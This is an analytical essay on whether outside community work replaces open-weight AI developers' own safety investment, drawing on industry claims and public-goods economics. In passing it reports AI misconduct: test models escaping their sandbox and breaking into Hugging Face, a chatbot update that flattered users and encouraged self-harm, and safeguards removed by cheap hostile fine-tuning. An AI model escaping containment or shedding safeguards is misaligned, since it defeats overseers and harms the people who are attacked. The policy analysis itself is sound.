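# Does the open-source community replace open-weight AI developers' own safety work?

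## What is an open-weight model, and what safety work does it need?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. GPT-5 and Claude are closed models, which users can reach only through a service their developers control. The strongest open-weight models tend to trail the strongest closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries.

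Companies that publish weights, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, argue that openness makes their models safer because many outsiders can test, audit and improve them. Whether that is right depends first on what safety work a model needs and who can do it.

### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the trained model is much cheaper. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that the weights do nothing on their own, but anyone who also has the model's architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together) can run the model or train it further with very little computing power.

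Developers can keep a model entirely to themselves, offer it through an app, or offer it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Some also let customers train a version of the model on the developer's own machines. All of these options count as closed. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file containing the model's weights. A few developers also publish the training data and training code.

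People often call open-weight models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, requires ordinary software to include source code in the form a programmer would prefer to work on. Under its 2024 *Open Source AI Definition*, weights qualify only if the developer also supplies the code that produced them and information about the training data. Llama does not qualify because Meta publishes the code for running the model but not for training it, and attaches a restrictive licence.

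The difference between open-source software and open-weight models matters for safety work because it limits how outsiders can fix flaws. Someone who finds a bug in open-source software can correct the faulty lines and rebuild the program. An open-weight model has no faulty lines to correct, and outsiders cannot repeat the training with better data because the developer has kept both the data and the code. They can still alter the finished weights.

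The usual way to alter a model's weights is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make the model's outputs more like it. A clinic can adapt a model to medical note-taking this way, and a research group can adapt one to a minority language, but fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper sceptical of restrictions on open weights, cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The paper rightly concludes that every model that customers can fine-tune has this weakness, including closed ones. However, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the examples customers send and close the account of anyone who abuses it. It can do neither when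 someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer.

### The safety tasks, from training data to incidents

The earliest safety task is filtering the training data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and they can remove documents on hazardous subjects so that the model never learns them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. According to the institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filtering was over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. The institute is describing its own research, so this is not an independent assessment.

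*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter needed less than 1% of the training run's computing power but removed many harmless documents. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI also tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter a good deal, and they complain that developers disclose too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

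The developer then trains the model for safety. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind of answers they rate highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. This requires specific examples of failure, which outsiders are good at finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one crowd-sourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Someone still has to use such attacks to train the model.

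Evaluators next test for dangerous capabilities by measuring how much a model could help someone, for example, build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Both developers and outside groups run these tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

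Evaluators can test a closed model more or less as customers will use it. An open-weight model needs a further test because strangers will modify it. Evaluators fine-tune the model towards harm or edit its weights directly, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, explains that sending a model requests and reading its answers gives only a lower bound on the harm a determined attacker could get out of it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for biological and cyber misuse and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. No standard procedure for such tests exists yet, so developers' results are difficult to compare.

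A guard model is a separate model that screens requests to the main model and the answers it gives, unlike filtering and safety training, which change the main model's weights. Several developers publish one alongside their main model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Whoever runs the weights can leave the guard model out, but the UK AI Security Institute still thinks guard models are worth having because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give companies that build products on the model a starting point.

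The provider of a closed model can watch for abuse while the model is in use, because every request passes through the provider's computers. The provider can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model sends nothing back to its developer. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect substitutes, such as studying abuse of comparable closed services or examining the modified copies that people post in public, but concede that these do not fully make up for the missing monitoring.

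The last task is to respond when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which ended use of the new one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of such a model can halt further downloads and publish a better version, but it cannot make anybody install it.

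The table sets out who can do each of these tasks.

| Task | Can only the developer do it? | What can outsiders do? | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Yes, because the developer alone decides what goes into the training run. | They can design filters and try them on models they train themselves. | Largely, because the knowledge stays missing until someone supplies it or trains it in. |
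| Safety training | Yes for the official version, since only the developer issues it. | They can fine-tune their own copy, which protects only the people who choose that copy. | Yes in unmodified copies, but further training can remove it. |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, though before release the developer decides who gets to test. | They can run the same tests as the developer, given the skill and the hardware. | Yes as a source of knowledge, but a bad result comes too late to stop the release. |
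| Testing after hostile modification | No, though before release outsiders need the developer to grant full access. | After release they can modify a copy and test it without asking anyone. | Yes, and again the result can change only what happens next. |
| Guard models | No, since a guard model needs no change to the weights. | They can build, publish and improve guard models of their own. | Only where the person running the model leaves the guard model on. |
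| Monitoring of use | Yes for the developer's own service, which nobody else can see into. | Companies that host the model can watch their own customers. | No for private copies, which report to nobody. |
| Response to incidents | Partly, since only the developer can correct the official version. | Hosting platforms can delete copies, and users can install corrections. | Only in part, because nobody can recall or update copies already downloaded. |

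The tasks that shape the weights take place before release, when outsiders do not have the weights. Only the developer can decide to give some outsiders earlier access, by inviting in auditors or releasing the model in stages. After release, nobody can apply the central controls of a closed service (monitoring, account bans, withdrawal) to downloaded copies. Outsiders are strongest at testing and at guard models, where they may well do more than the developer.

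Tse and colleagues describe open release as shifting the burden of safety to the training data before release, and to hosting platforms and the companies that build on the model afterward. Safety work at one stage does not make up for missing work at the other. If an outside tester discovers that a model can provide too much information about dangerous viruses, the developer may use the finding to filter the next model's training data better. The model already in circulation can still provide that information, even if the developer releases a corrected version.

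Closed services are vulnerable too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. But a closed provider can notice a bypass and respond to it.

### What would count as replacing the developer's work

Outside contributors are people who do safety work on a model but do not work for its developer. Some are volunteers, and others are paid, such as the staff of the UK AI Security Institute. Internal safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that the developer puts into safety work. Substitution means that outside work leads the developer to invest less than it otherwise would. The two are complements if outside work makes the developer's own work more valuable, which gives the developer reason to invest more.

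Substitution is the claim that a developer's actual investment in safety, *I*, is smaller than *I*₀, the amount the same developer would invest if it expected no outside help. This comparison does not include the amount of outside work, and nobody can observe *I*₀.

Suppose a developer employs 20 safety researchers while a thousand outsiders study its model. If it would have employed 20 anyway, there is no substitution, and all the outsiders' work is additional. Now suppose another developer employs 200 but would have employed 260 had it not counted on the community. This developer is substituting community work for some of its own, even though its safety team is ten times the size of the first developer's. So neither a lot of outside activity nor a small safety team shows substitution.

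A company may have a small safety team for many reasons, such as being short of money, being in a hurry, or being convinced that its model is harmless. Open-weight developers have a further reason to spend less on safeguards, because a safeguard is worth less to them if strangers can undo it. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that any such safeguard resists tampering only to some degree. This motive is easy to confuse with reliance on the community, but it could lead a developer to cut its spending even if no outsider ever looked at the model.

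Outside work can replace a developer's own safety work even if it is poor or a different kind of work. For example, a developer might skip filtering its training data because it trusts the community to find problems later. The community might then find many problems but be unable to remove the harmful knowledge from copies of the model already in circulation. The developer would have saved money and the public would be worse off, even though the number of outside papers and bug reports would look impressive.

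Risk assessment already relies on comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this complex to estimate in practice, since it also depends on a counterfactual. Better evidence of substitution would be a change in a developer's own safety investment after outside help grew or shrank, or internal documents that explain why it dropped a task. Comparing an open-weight developer with a closed one is weaker evidence, because the two usually differ in revenue and legal exposure as well as in how much outside help they expect.

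## What do Meta, Mistral and others claim outside contributors do for safety?

Companies that publish weights make three claims about outside contributors, often without distinguishing between them. They claim that outsiders add to the developer's own safety work. Some suggest that outsiders can do part of that work instead of the developer. Some also hold that the company that builds a product on a model is responsible for its safety, not the company that trained the model.

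Only the idea that outsiders can take over the developer's work amounts to substitution, and companies seldom state it outright.

### Outsiders as extra testers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, that open-source AI "should be significantly safer since the systems are more transparent" and many people can scrutinise them. He was writing about unintentional harm, which the people running a model do not want. He put most worries about AI in that category, from the influence of AI systems on billions of people to the catastrophes of science fiction. Scrutiny does less about intentional harm, because a flaw report helps a hospital that wants a safe chatbot but does not stop someone who wants to use the model for harm.

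Mistral had made a similar argument when it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) predicted that open models would soon outperform proprietary ones for most purposes, as open web browsers and operating systems had done. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* quotes Mistral's safety argument that open models let public institutions and private companies "audit generative systems for flaws" and detect misuse. Mistral evidently had organisations with paid staff in mind as well as volunteers.

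The argument has merit. A developer's own testers can try only the languages, uses and attacks they think of, and they work for a company that wants to release the model. Outsiders bring other expertise and have less reason to want the model to pass. With a closed model, they can usually see only its outputs, on the provider's terms. With downloaded weights, they can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it, and repeat a test years later on the same version.

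Many academics and campaigners outside the industry agree. They signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as did Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, both then at Meta. The 1,821 signatories say that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and they want openness to support independent research and help regulators monitor large AI systems. They also acknowledge that they disagree about how developers should release open models, so signing the statement does not mean endorsing the publication of any particular model's weights.

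The claim received its widest corporate support in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the push behind the letter began after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading American models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights.

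Most of the letter concerns competition and access, but its signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, they write, a broad community can examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They also ask policymakers to expand researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks, which implies that publishing the weights is not enough to get the testing done.

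Meta had wavered in the meantime. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg now cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, as a reason for caution about open-sourcing models. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* recounts that the company then gave priority to proprietary models it could charge for. Zuckerberg's caution makes sense only if some risks remain, or grow, when everybody has the weights. If wide scrutiny were the main thing that made a model safe, the most powerful models should be published first.

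Mark Zuckerberg returned to the case for openness on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer the same day as the essay and promised the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

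Zuckerberg writes that open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". The point about upgrades is weaker for AI models, because a company installs a software patch to protect itself from attack, while someone misusing a model has every reason to keep the old version.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also makes a bolder argument about alignment, which he defines as making an AI agent share its user's goals. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" such agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. But popularity is a poor test of safety, because people may like a fault, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. An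 agent that shares its user's goals would also satisfy a user who wants help with a crime.

However, Zuckerberg still wants AI companies to work on safety themselves rather than leave it to users. He wants them to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and to give governments technical staff and early copies of models still in training. He also promises that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. These promises commit Meta to internal safety procedures but do not specify how much it will spend on testing.

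### The Hugging Face intrusion

Three days after the letter, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than a hundred partners, including Mistral and Microsoft. They intend to build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs. Microsoft has a scanner in which several agents search for exploitable bugs and debate what they find. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, has offered a file format that stores weights without letting hidden code run. The partners are therefore contributing their own work, but most of it protects the software around a model and doesn't change the model's behaviour.

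NVIDIA's main example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI system, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into Hugging Face.

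Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours instead of days and sent no attack data outside the company.

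Others have since credited open models with more than Hugging Face did. NVIDIA says GLM 5.2 helped "contain the intrusion", and Meta writes in its essay that Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". In its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 only with the forensic analysis. It separately lists what it did to stop the attack, such as closing the flawed code paths, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The analysis may well have guided some of those repairs, but Hugging Face does not claim that GLM 5.2 carried them out.

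The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable model under their own control. But nobody involved found a flaw in GLM 5.2, reported one to Z.AI or improved the model's safeguards, so it doesn't show that outsiders make open-weight models safer. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would process material that the closed models' guardrails blocked, and attackers can download it too.

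Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson from the attack than its admirers did. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed provider could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have to send it their data. The attack does support one of the letter's points, that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. The attacking models were OpenAI's, and at least one of them was still unreleased.

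### Who is responsible for a model's safety?

Mensch has argued that deployers should be responsible for safety. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports a talk he gave shortly after the release of Mistral 7B, which would explain how to make a bomb when Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused. "It was not a mistake," he said. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He said the best way to make a model safe was to build one that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. In his view, responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", while companies like Mistral should supply the tools for adding guardrails.

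Mensch's division of labour makes sense when a responsible company stands between the model and its user. A company that makes a homework helper knows that its users are children and can block far more than a general-purpose model should, including answers that a toxicologist needs. But someone who downloads the weights to learn how to make a bomb uses the model directly, without a company to add safeguards.

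Mistral has largely kept to this position. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls guardrails around the model critical to protecting the products customers build, and offers them a tool that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits uses such as weapons development and fraud on the company's own platform, but does not apply to its open-source models. Mistral could hardly enforce such a policy on private copies, but the exclusion leaves the people who run them to set their own rules, subject to the law and the licence.

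NVIDIA makes the milder argument that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, guardrails and logs, and the deployer controls much of that system. But it does not suggest that this releases the developer from responsibility.

Of these companies, Mistral has come closest to claiming that outsiders can do the developer's work, in a note about Mistral 7B. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had compiled 178 questions and answers from the model. These and 404 Media's own tests showed that it would readily discuss topics such as the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Mistral then added the note to its release page, writing that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company looked forward to working with the community on ways to make it respect guardrails. Röttger objected that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them.

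The note invited outsiders to help build something Mistral had left out, but it does not prove that Mistral left it out because outsiders could build it. Mensch said Mistral wanted a model without restrictions. If so, it might have released the same model even without a community to turn to. Mistral was also only a few months old and had raised €105 million, so it probably lacked time and staff more than money.

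### The case against

The letter's signatories concede the main difficulty, which is that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and can hardly track or undo the changes other people make to it. They answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that many teams can then find and repair vulnerabilities. This is a good answer for vulnerabilities in defenders' software, but it offers no way to repair a model that its user has deliberately made dangerous.

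The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". On biological risk, Zuckerberg similarly proposes that developers adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Waiting for evidence is riskier with open weights, because every model released in the meantime remains available after the harm occurs.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July 2026. He said he had never advocated banning open weights, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic disputes two claims that Amodei finds in the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

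Amodei's main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. Giving more people access to the model would not shorten that time by much. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that decisions about which ones are too dangerous are based on evidence.

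Amodei somewhat overstates the claim he opposes, since the signatories say only that openness "may" be a path to safety. But his objection also holds against this weaker claim. Whether outside scrutiny outweighs the added misuse has to be established for each model and each danger, and cannot be inferred from the history of software.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Every additional model creates demand for NVIDIA's chips, while cheap open models threaten Anthropic's margins. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest does not fully explain companies' positions.

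Critics who don't sell models raise some of the same problems. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, accepts that community review generally makes ordinary open-source software more secure. But it says this benefit doesn't carry over straightforwardly to open weights, because users can easily remove a model's guardrails and nobody can recall the copies. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, CFG researchers Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel also object that the developer alone decides whether to release a model. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. They want developers to be as committed to safety as they are to openness, which would mean more internal work whatever outsiders contribute.

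Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* shares the worry about retraining but opposes spending effort on a ban now. It estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives society some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. That warning comes from the closed models' lead, not from scrutiny of open weights.

### What has to be true

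Outside contributors can make open-weight models safer on balance only if they examine them. Anyone can test a model once its weights are published, but no one is required to. A popular model from a famous company may attract thousands of researchers, while a less popular one with the same dangerous capability attracts very few.

Outside contributors who test models also have to examine the most serious dangers. A test of 178 questions showed that Mistral 7B would answer almost anything, but finding out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes specialists, and some of what they find may be too dangerous to publish.

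When outside contributors find a problem, someone has to fix it, and the fix has to reach the copies in use. Röttger's work on Mistral 7B was the kind of outside scrutiny that advocates of openness promise, and it led Mistral to correct its description of the model. But the model was already spreading as a torrent, a file that users copy from one another's computers, so Mistral could no longer change or withdraw it.

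Lastly, the developer has to keep doing its own safety work. Suppose a developer counts on outsiders and drops tests that would have found 40 serious flaws before release, and the outsiders then find 30 after release. Even if the developer would have missed all 30, the public has lost more than it gained. The developer could also have changed the weights in response to the 40 before releasing them. Zuckerberg has promised reviews by Meta's board, and Mensch has accepted a duty to provide guardrail tools. The open letter that both their companies signed does not commit its signatories to testing their own models.

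## When does outside work replace a developer's own, and when does it add to it?

Economists who study public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid for them, examine why one party does less when another does more. A flood wall is a public good, and the safety of a widely used open-weight model largely is too. A researcher who finds a flaw in Llama and publishes a fix helps everyone who applies it, including Meta and companies that have never paid for testing.

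### Paying less because others pay

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each divide their money between their own consumption and a public good, taking everyone else's contributions as given. The model has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. If a little wealth moves from one contributor to another, total contributions stay the same, because the recipient's contribution rises by exactly as much as the other's falls.

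The same happens when a government taxes givers to pay for the public good. As Andreoni and Kanbur explain in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), givers then reduce their private gifts by the full amount of the tax. Someone who would have given £100 towards a flood wall gives £70 if they also pay £30 in tax for it.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that this result holds when money moves among people who contribute both before and after the transfer. Money from people who had given nothing can raise the total. That matters here because taxpayers, not developers, fund bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

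How much such money raises the total depends on how the developer sets its budget. In the model, a contributor chooses the total it wants based on its own wealth plus what others contribute, so outside help works like extra wealth. A developer that would put ten cents of every extra dollar into safety cuts its own work by 90 cents when outsiders contribute a dollar's worth. A company that weighs only the harm it can prevent against the cost, regardless of its wealth, cuts the full dollar.

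### How the efforts combine

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied this reasoning to computer security, where reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Each party in his model weighs its effort against its own gain from a system that works, and ignores everyone else's. These efforts can combine in different ways. In Varian's example, a city's defence may depend on the total work that goes into one wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the highest of them.

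When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each party has a target for the total and supplies only what the others don't. Each extra unit of work from outsiders then reduces the developer's own work by one unit. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost ends up doing all the work, and the rest free ride. Searching a model for flaws roughly fits this case if the developer and the outsiders would look in the same places.

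Adding more people doesn't always help. Varian finds that if all the parties are identical, total effort in equilibrium stays the same however many join, while the efficient amount grows because more people benefit. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) shows that adding redundancy, such as by assigning several employees to a job that any of them could do alone, can even make a system less reliable because of free riding.

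When only the best effort counts, a single party again does the work. Guard models come close to this case, because a company that installs the best one available gets little from the second best. An outside guard model may lead a developer to stop making its own, but only if the outside model is good enough.

When safety depends on whoever does the least, outside work encourages the developer's own. Nobody gains by doing more than the least active party, so each matches the others up to its own target. Reporting and repairing flaws works this way. A developer with enough engineers to repair ten flaws a month has reason to keep them all busy if outsiders report ten, but not if they report only two. But everybody can also end up doing nothing, since nobody wants to start alone. Varian also finds that adding parties tends to make such a system less reliable, which is a problem where an attacker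 can pick the least protected copy of a model.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. A model's expected harm is *L* if nobody does any safety work. The developer supplies *s* units of safety effort at a cost of *c* per unit, and outsiders supply *v* units at no cost to the developer. The example assumes that this effort reduces expected harm to *L*·exp(−(*s* + *v*)), so each unit, whoever supplies it, removes about 63% of the remaining harm.

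The developer wants to keep the sum of its costs and the harm, *cs* + *L*·exp(−(*s* + *v*)), as low as possible. It should add effort until the next bit costs as much as the harm it prevents, which gives

*s* = ln(*L*/*c*) − *v*,

or zero if that number is negative. If *L* is 20 times *c*, the developer's target is ln 20, or about 3.0. With no outside help it supplies all 3.0 itself. If outsiders supply 1, it supplies 2.0, and total protection has not changed.

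In practice, much of the harm from a model falls on people who have no dealings with its developer, whereas the calculation so far has the developer bearing all of it. If the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, its target falls to ln 4, about 1.4. The table shows the remaining harm to everyone in multiples of *c*. With no protection, that harm would be 20*c*.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Outside work | Developer's own work | Total protection | Remaining harm |
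|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A fifth | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| A fifth | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| A fifth | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The first unit of outside work saves the developer money but doesn't reduce harm to the public. Outside work reduces harm only after the developer has stopped spending on safety altogether. Even then, the total protection of 2.0 is above the developer's target but well below the 3.0 that would be best for society, assuming outside work costs society as much as the developer's.

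The developer also has to decide how much safety work to do before it knows how much outside help will come, and overestimating that help does more damage than the help itself. Suppose the developer bears a fifth of the harm, expects one unit of outside work, and gets none. Protection is then 0.4 and the remaining harm is 13.6, compared with 5.0 if it had expected none.

The work may also fall to outsiders when the developer could do it more cheaply. In Varian's model, the party that cares most relative to its costs does all of it. Suppose a public institute cares about the remaining four fifths of the harm, but pays twice as much as the developer for each unit of protection because it lacks the training data and code. Its target is ln(16/2), or about 2.1 units, which is above the developer's 1.4, so it does all the work and spends about 4.2. The developer could have provided 3.0 units by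 spending 3.0.

### The developer moves first

In the example, the developer and the outsiders choose at the same time. But with an open-weight model, the developer does most of its work before release, and outsiders then see what is missing. Varian (1990) shows in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* that this order can make free riding worse, because whoever goes first can deliberately leave the work to the other.

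The developer that bears all the harm would supply 3.0 units of protection by itself. Suppose outsiders will raise protection to 2.0, but only if they find less than that. If the developer does the work, it bears 3.0 in effort and 1.0 in remaining harm, a total of 4.0. If it does nothing, it bears 2.7 in harm and no effort. So the developer does nothing, and protection falls from 3.0 to 2.0, even though this developer cares more about the harm than the outsiders do.

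Leaving safety work to outsiders works only if the developer cannot easily return to finish it, because outsiders who expected the developer to return would wait. Publishing weights makes the developer's choice hard to reverse.

Varian concludes that the party that cares least should go first. In an open-weight release, developers go first. If they care less about harm than outsiders do, that order doesn't reduce safety in this model, because the outsiders would have done the work anyway. The danger comes from developers that care a lot about harm and are confident in the community.

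### When outside work does not replace the developer's

If the tasks are separate, outside work doesn't change how much the developer does. Suppose a developer filters its training data to prevent harm from biological weapons, while outsiders build tools against harassment in languages the developer's staff don't speak. Neither reduces the harm the other addresses. If the biological harm is 20 times the cost of a unit of effort, the developer supplies 3.0 units whatever the outsiders do.

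Outside work can also make the developer's own work more productive. A public collection of successful attacks, for example, gives its engineers better material for safety training. In a simple version, expected harm is *L*·exp(−*s*(1 + *v*)), so one unit of outside work doubles the effect of everything the developer does. The developer's best choice becomes

*s* = ln((1 + *v*)·*L*/*c*) / (1 + *v*).

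When *L*/*c* is 1.5, moving *v* from 0 to 1 raises the developer's effort from 0.41 to 0.55. When *L*/*c* is 20, the same change lowers it from 3.0 to 1.8.

The results differ because higher productivity makes each hour of safety work more worth paying for but also reduces the number of hours the developer needs. A developer that was doing little does more, because it still has plenty of harm left to prevent, while one that was doing a lot has already prevented most of the harm and uses part of the gain to cut its spending. In this example, doubling productivity raises effort only if *L*/*c* is below 2. Only the harm the developer bears counts, so a company that bears very little of it may respond best to help that makes its work more productive.

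The developer that cuts its effort from 3.0 to 1.8 substitutes outside work for its own, but the public is safer. Each unit of effort now counts double, so protection rises from 3.0 to about 3.7 and the remaining harm halves. A falling safety budget therefore does not by itself prove that a model has become more dangerous.

### How complete is crowding out in practice?

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the theory on 108 economics students, who played for cash in groups of three. In each round, every player had seven tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund. Andreoni chose the payoffs so that each player would contribute three in equilibrium. Another version required everyone to contribute at least two tokens, so each would add only one more in equilibrium.

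On average, players with the compulsory two-token contribution gave 0.57 tokens more in total than players without it. If crowding out were complete, the totals would have been equal. Players with the compulsory contribution gave 1.43 fewer tokens voluntarily, so 71.5% of it was crowded out. In the last round with each group, when players had nothing to gain from encouraging their partners, crowding out rose to 84%. Andreoni cites studies of real donations that found much less crowding out, with estimates of 5% and 28% for charitable giving in general and 13% for public radio.

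Andreoni (1990) had already proposed an explanation, which is that people value their own giving as well as what it pays for. Someone who enjoys supporting a radio station does not regard a government grant as a perfect replacement for their own donation.

These percentages can't be applied to AI developers, because companies are not donors and the experiment replaced voluntary contributions with compulsory ones from the same people, not with work by outsiders. But crowding out was incomplete even in a laboratory game that Andreoni designed to favour it, so one-for-one replacement is better treated as an extreme case than as a forecast. It may not be the upper limit, though, because Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Developers are in a similar position, since they don't know in advance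 how many skilled people will test their models or how hard those people will try.

### What pushes developers to do more

Reputation gives a company something like a donor's pleasure in giving, because customers may credit it for its own safety work but not for work by strangers. If the developer that bears a fifth of the harm also gains goodwill worth half the cost of each unit of effort, its target rises from 1.4 to 2.1 units. However, each unit of outside work still replaces one unit of its own, so one outside unit reduces its effort from 2.1 to 1.1.

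Concern for its reputation makes a developer rely less on outside safety work only when the developer's first safety work earns more goodwill than the same amount of later work. For instance, banks and hospitals might refuse to buy any model whose developer has published no tests of its own. A developer that wants to sell to them will then keep some testing staff, no matter how many outsiders examine the model.

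Liability also raises the developer's target, because the developer then bears more of the harm. Varian shows that when the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the right fine equals the harm to everyone else and falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply.

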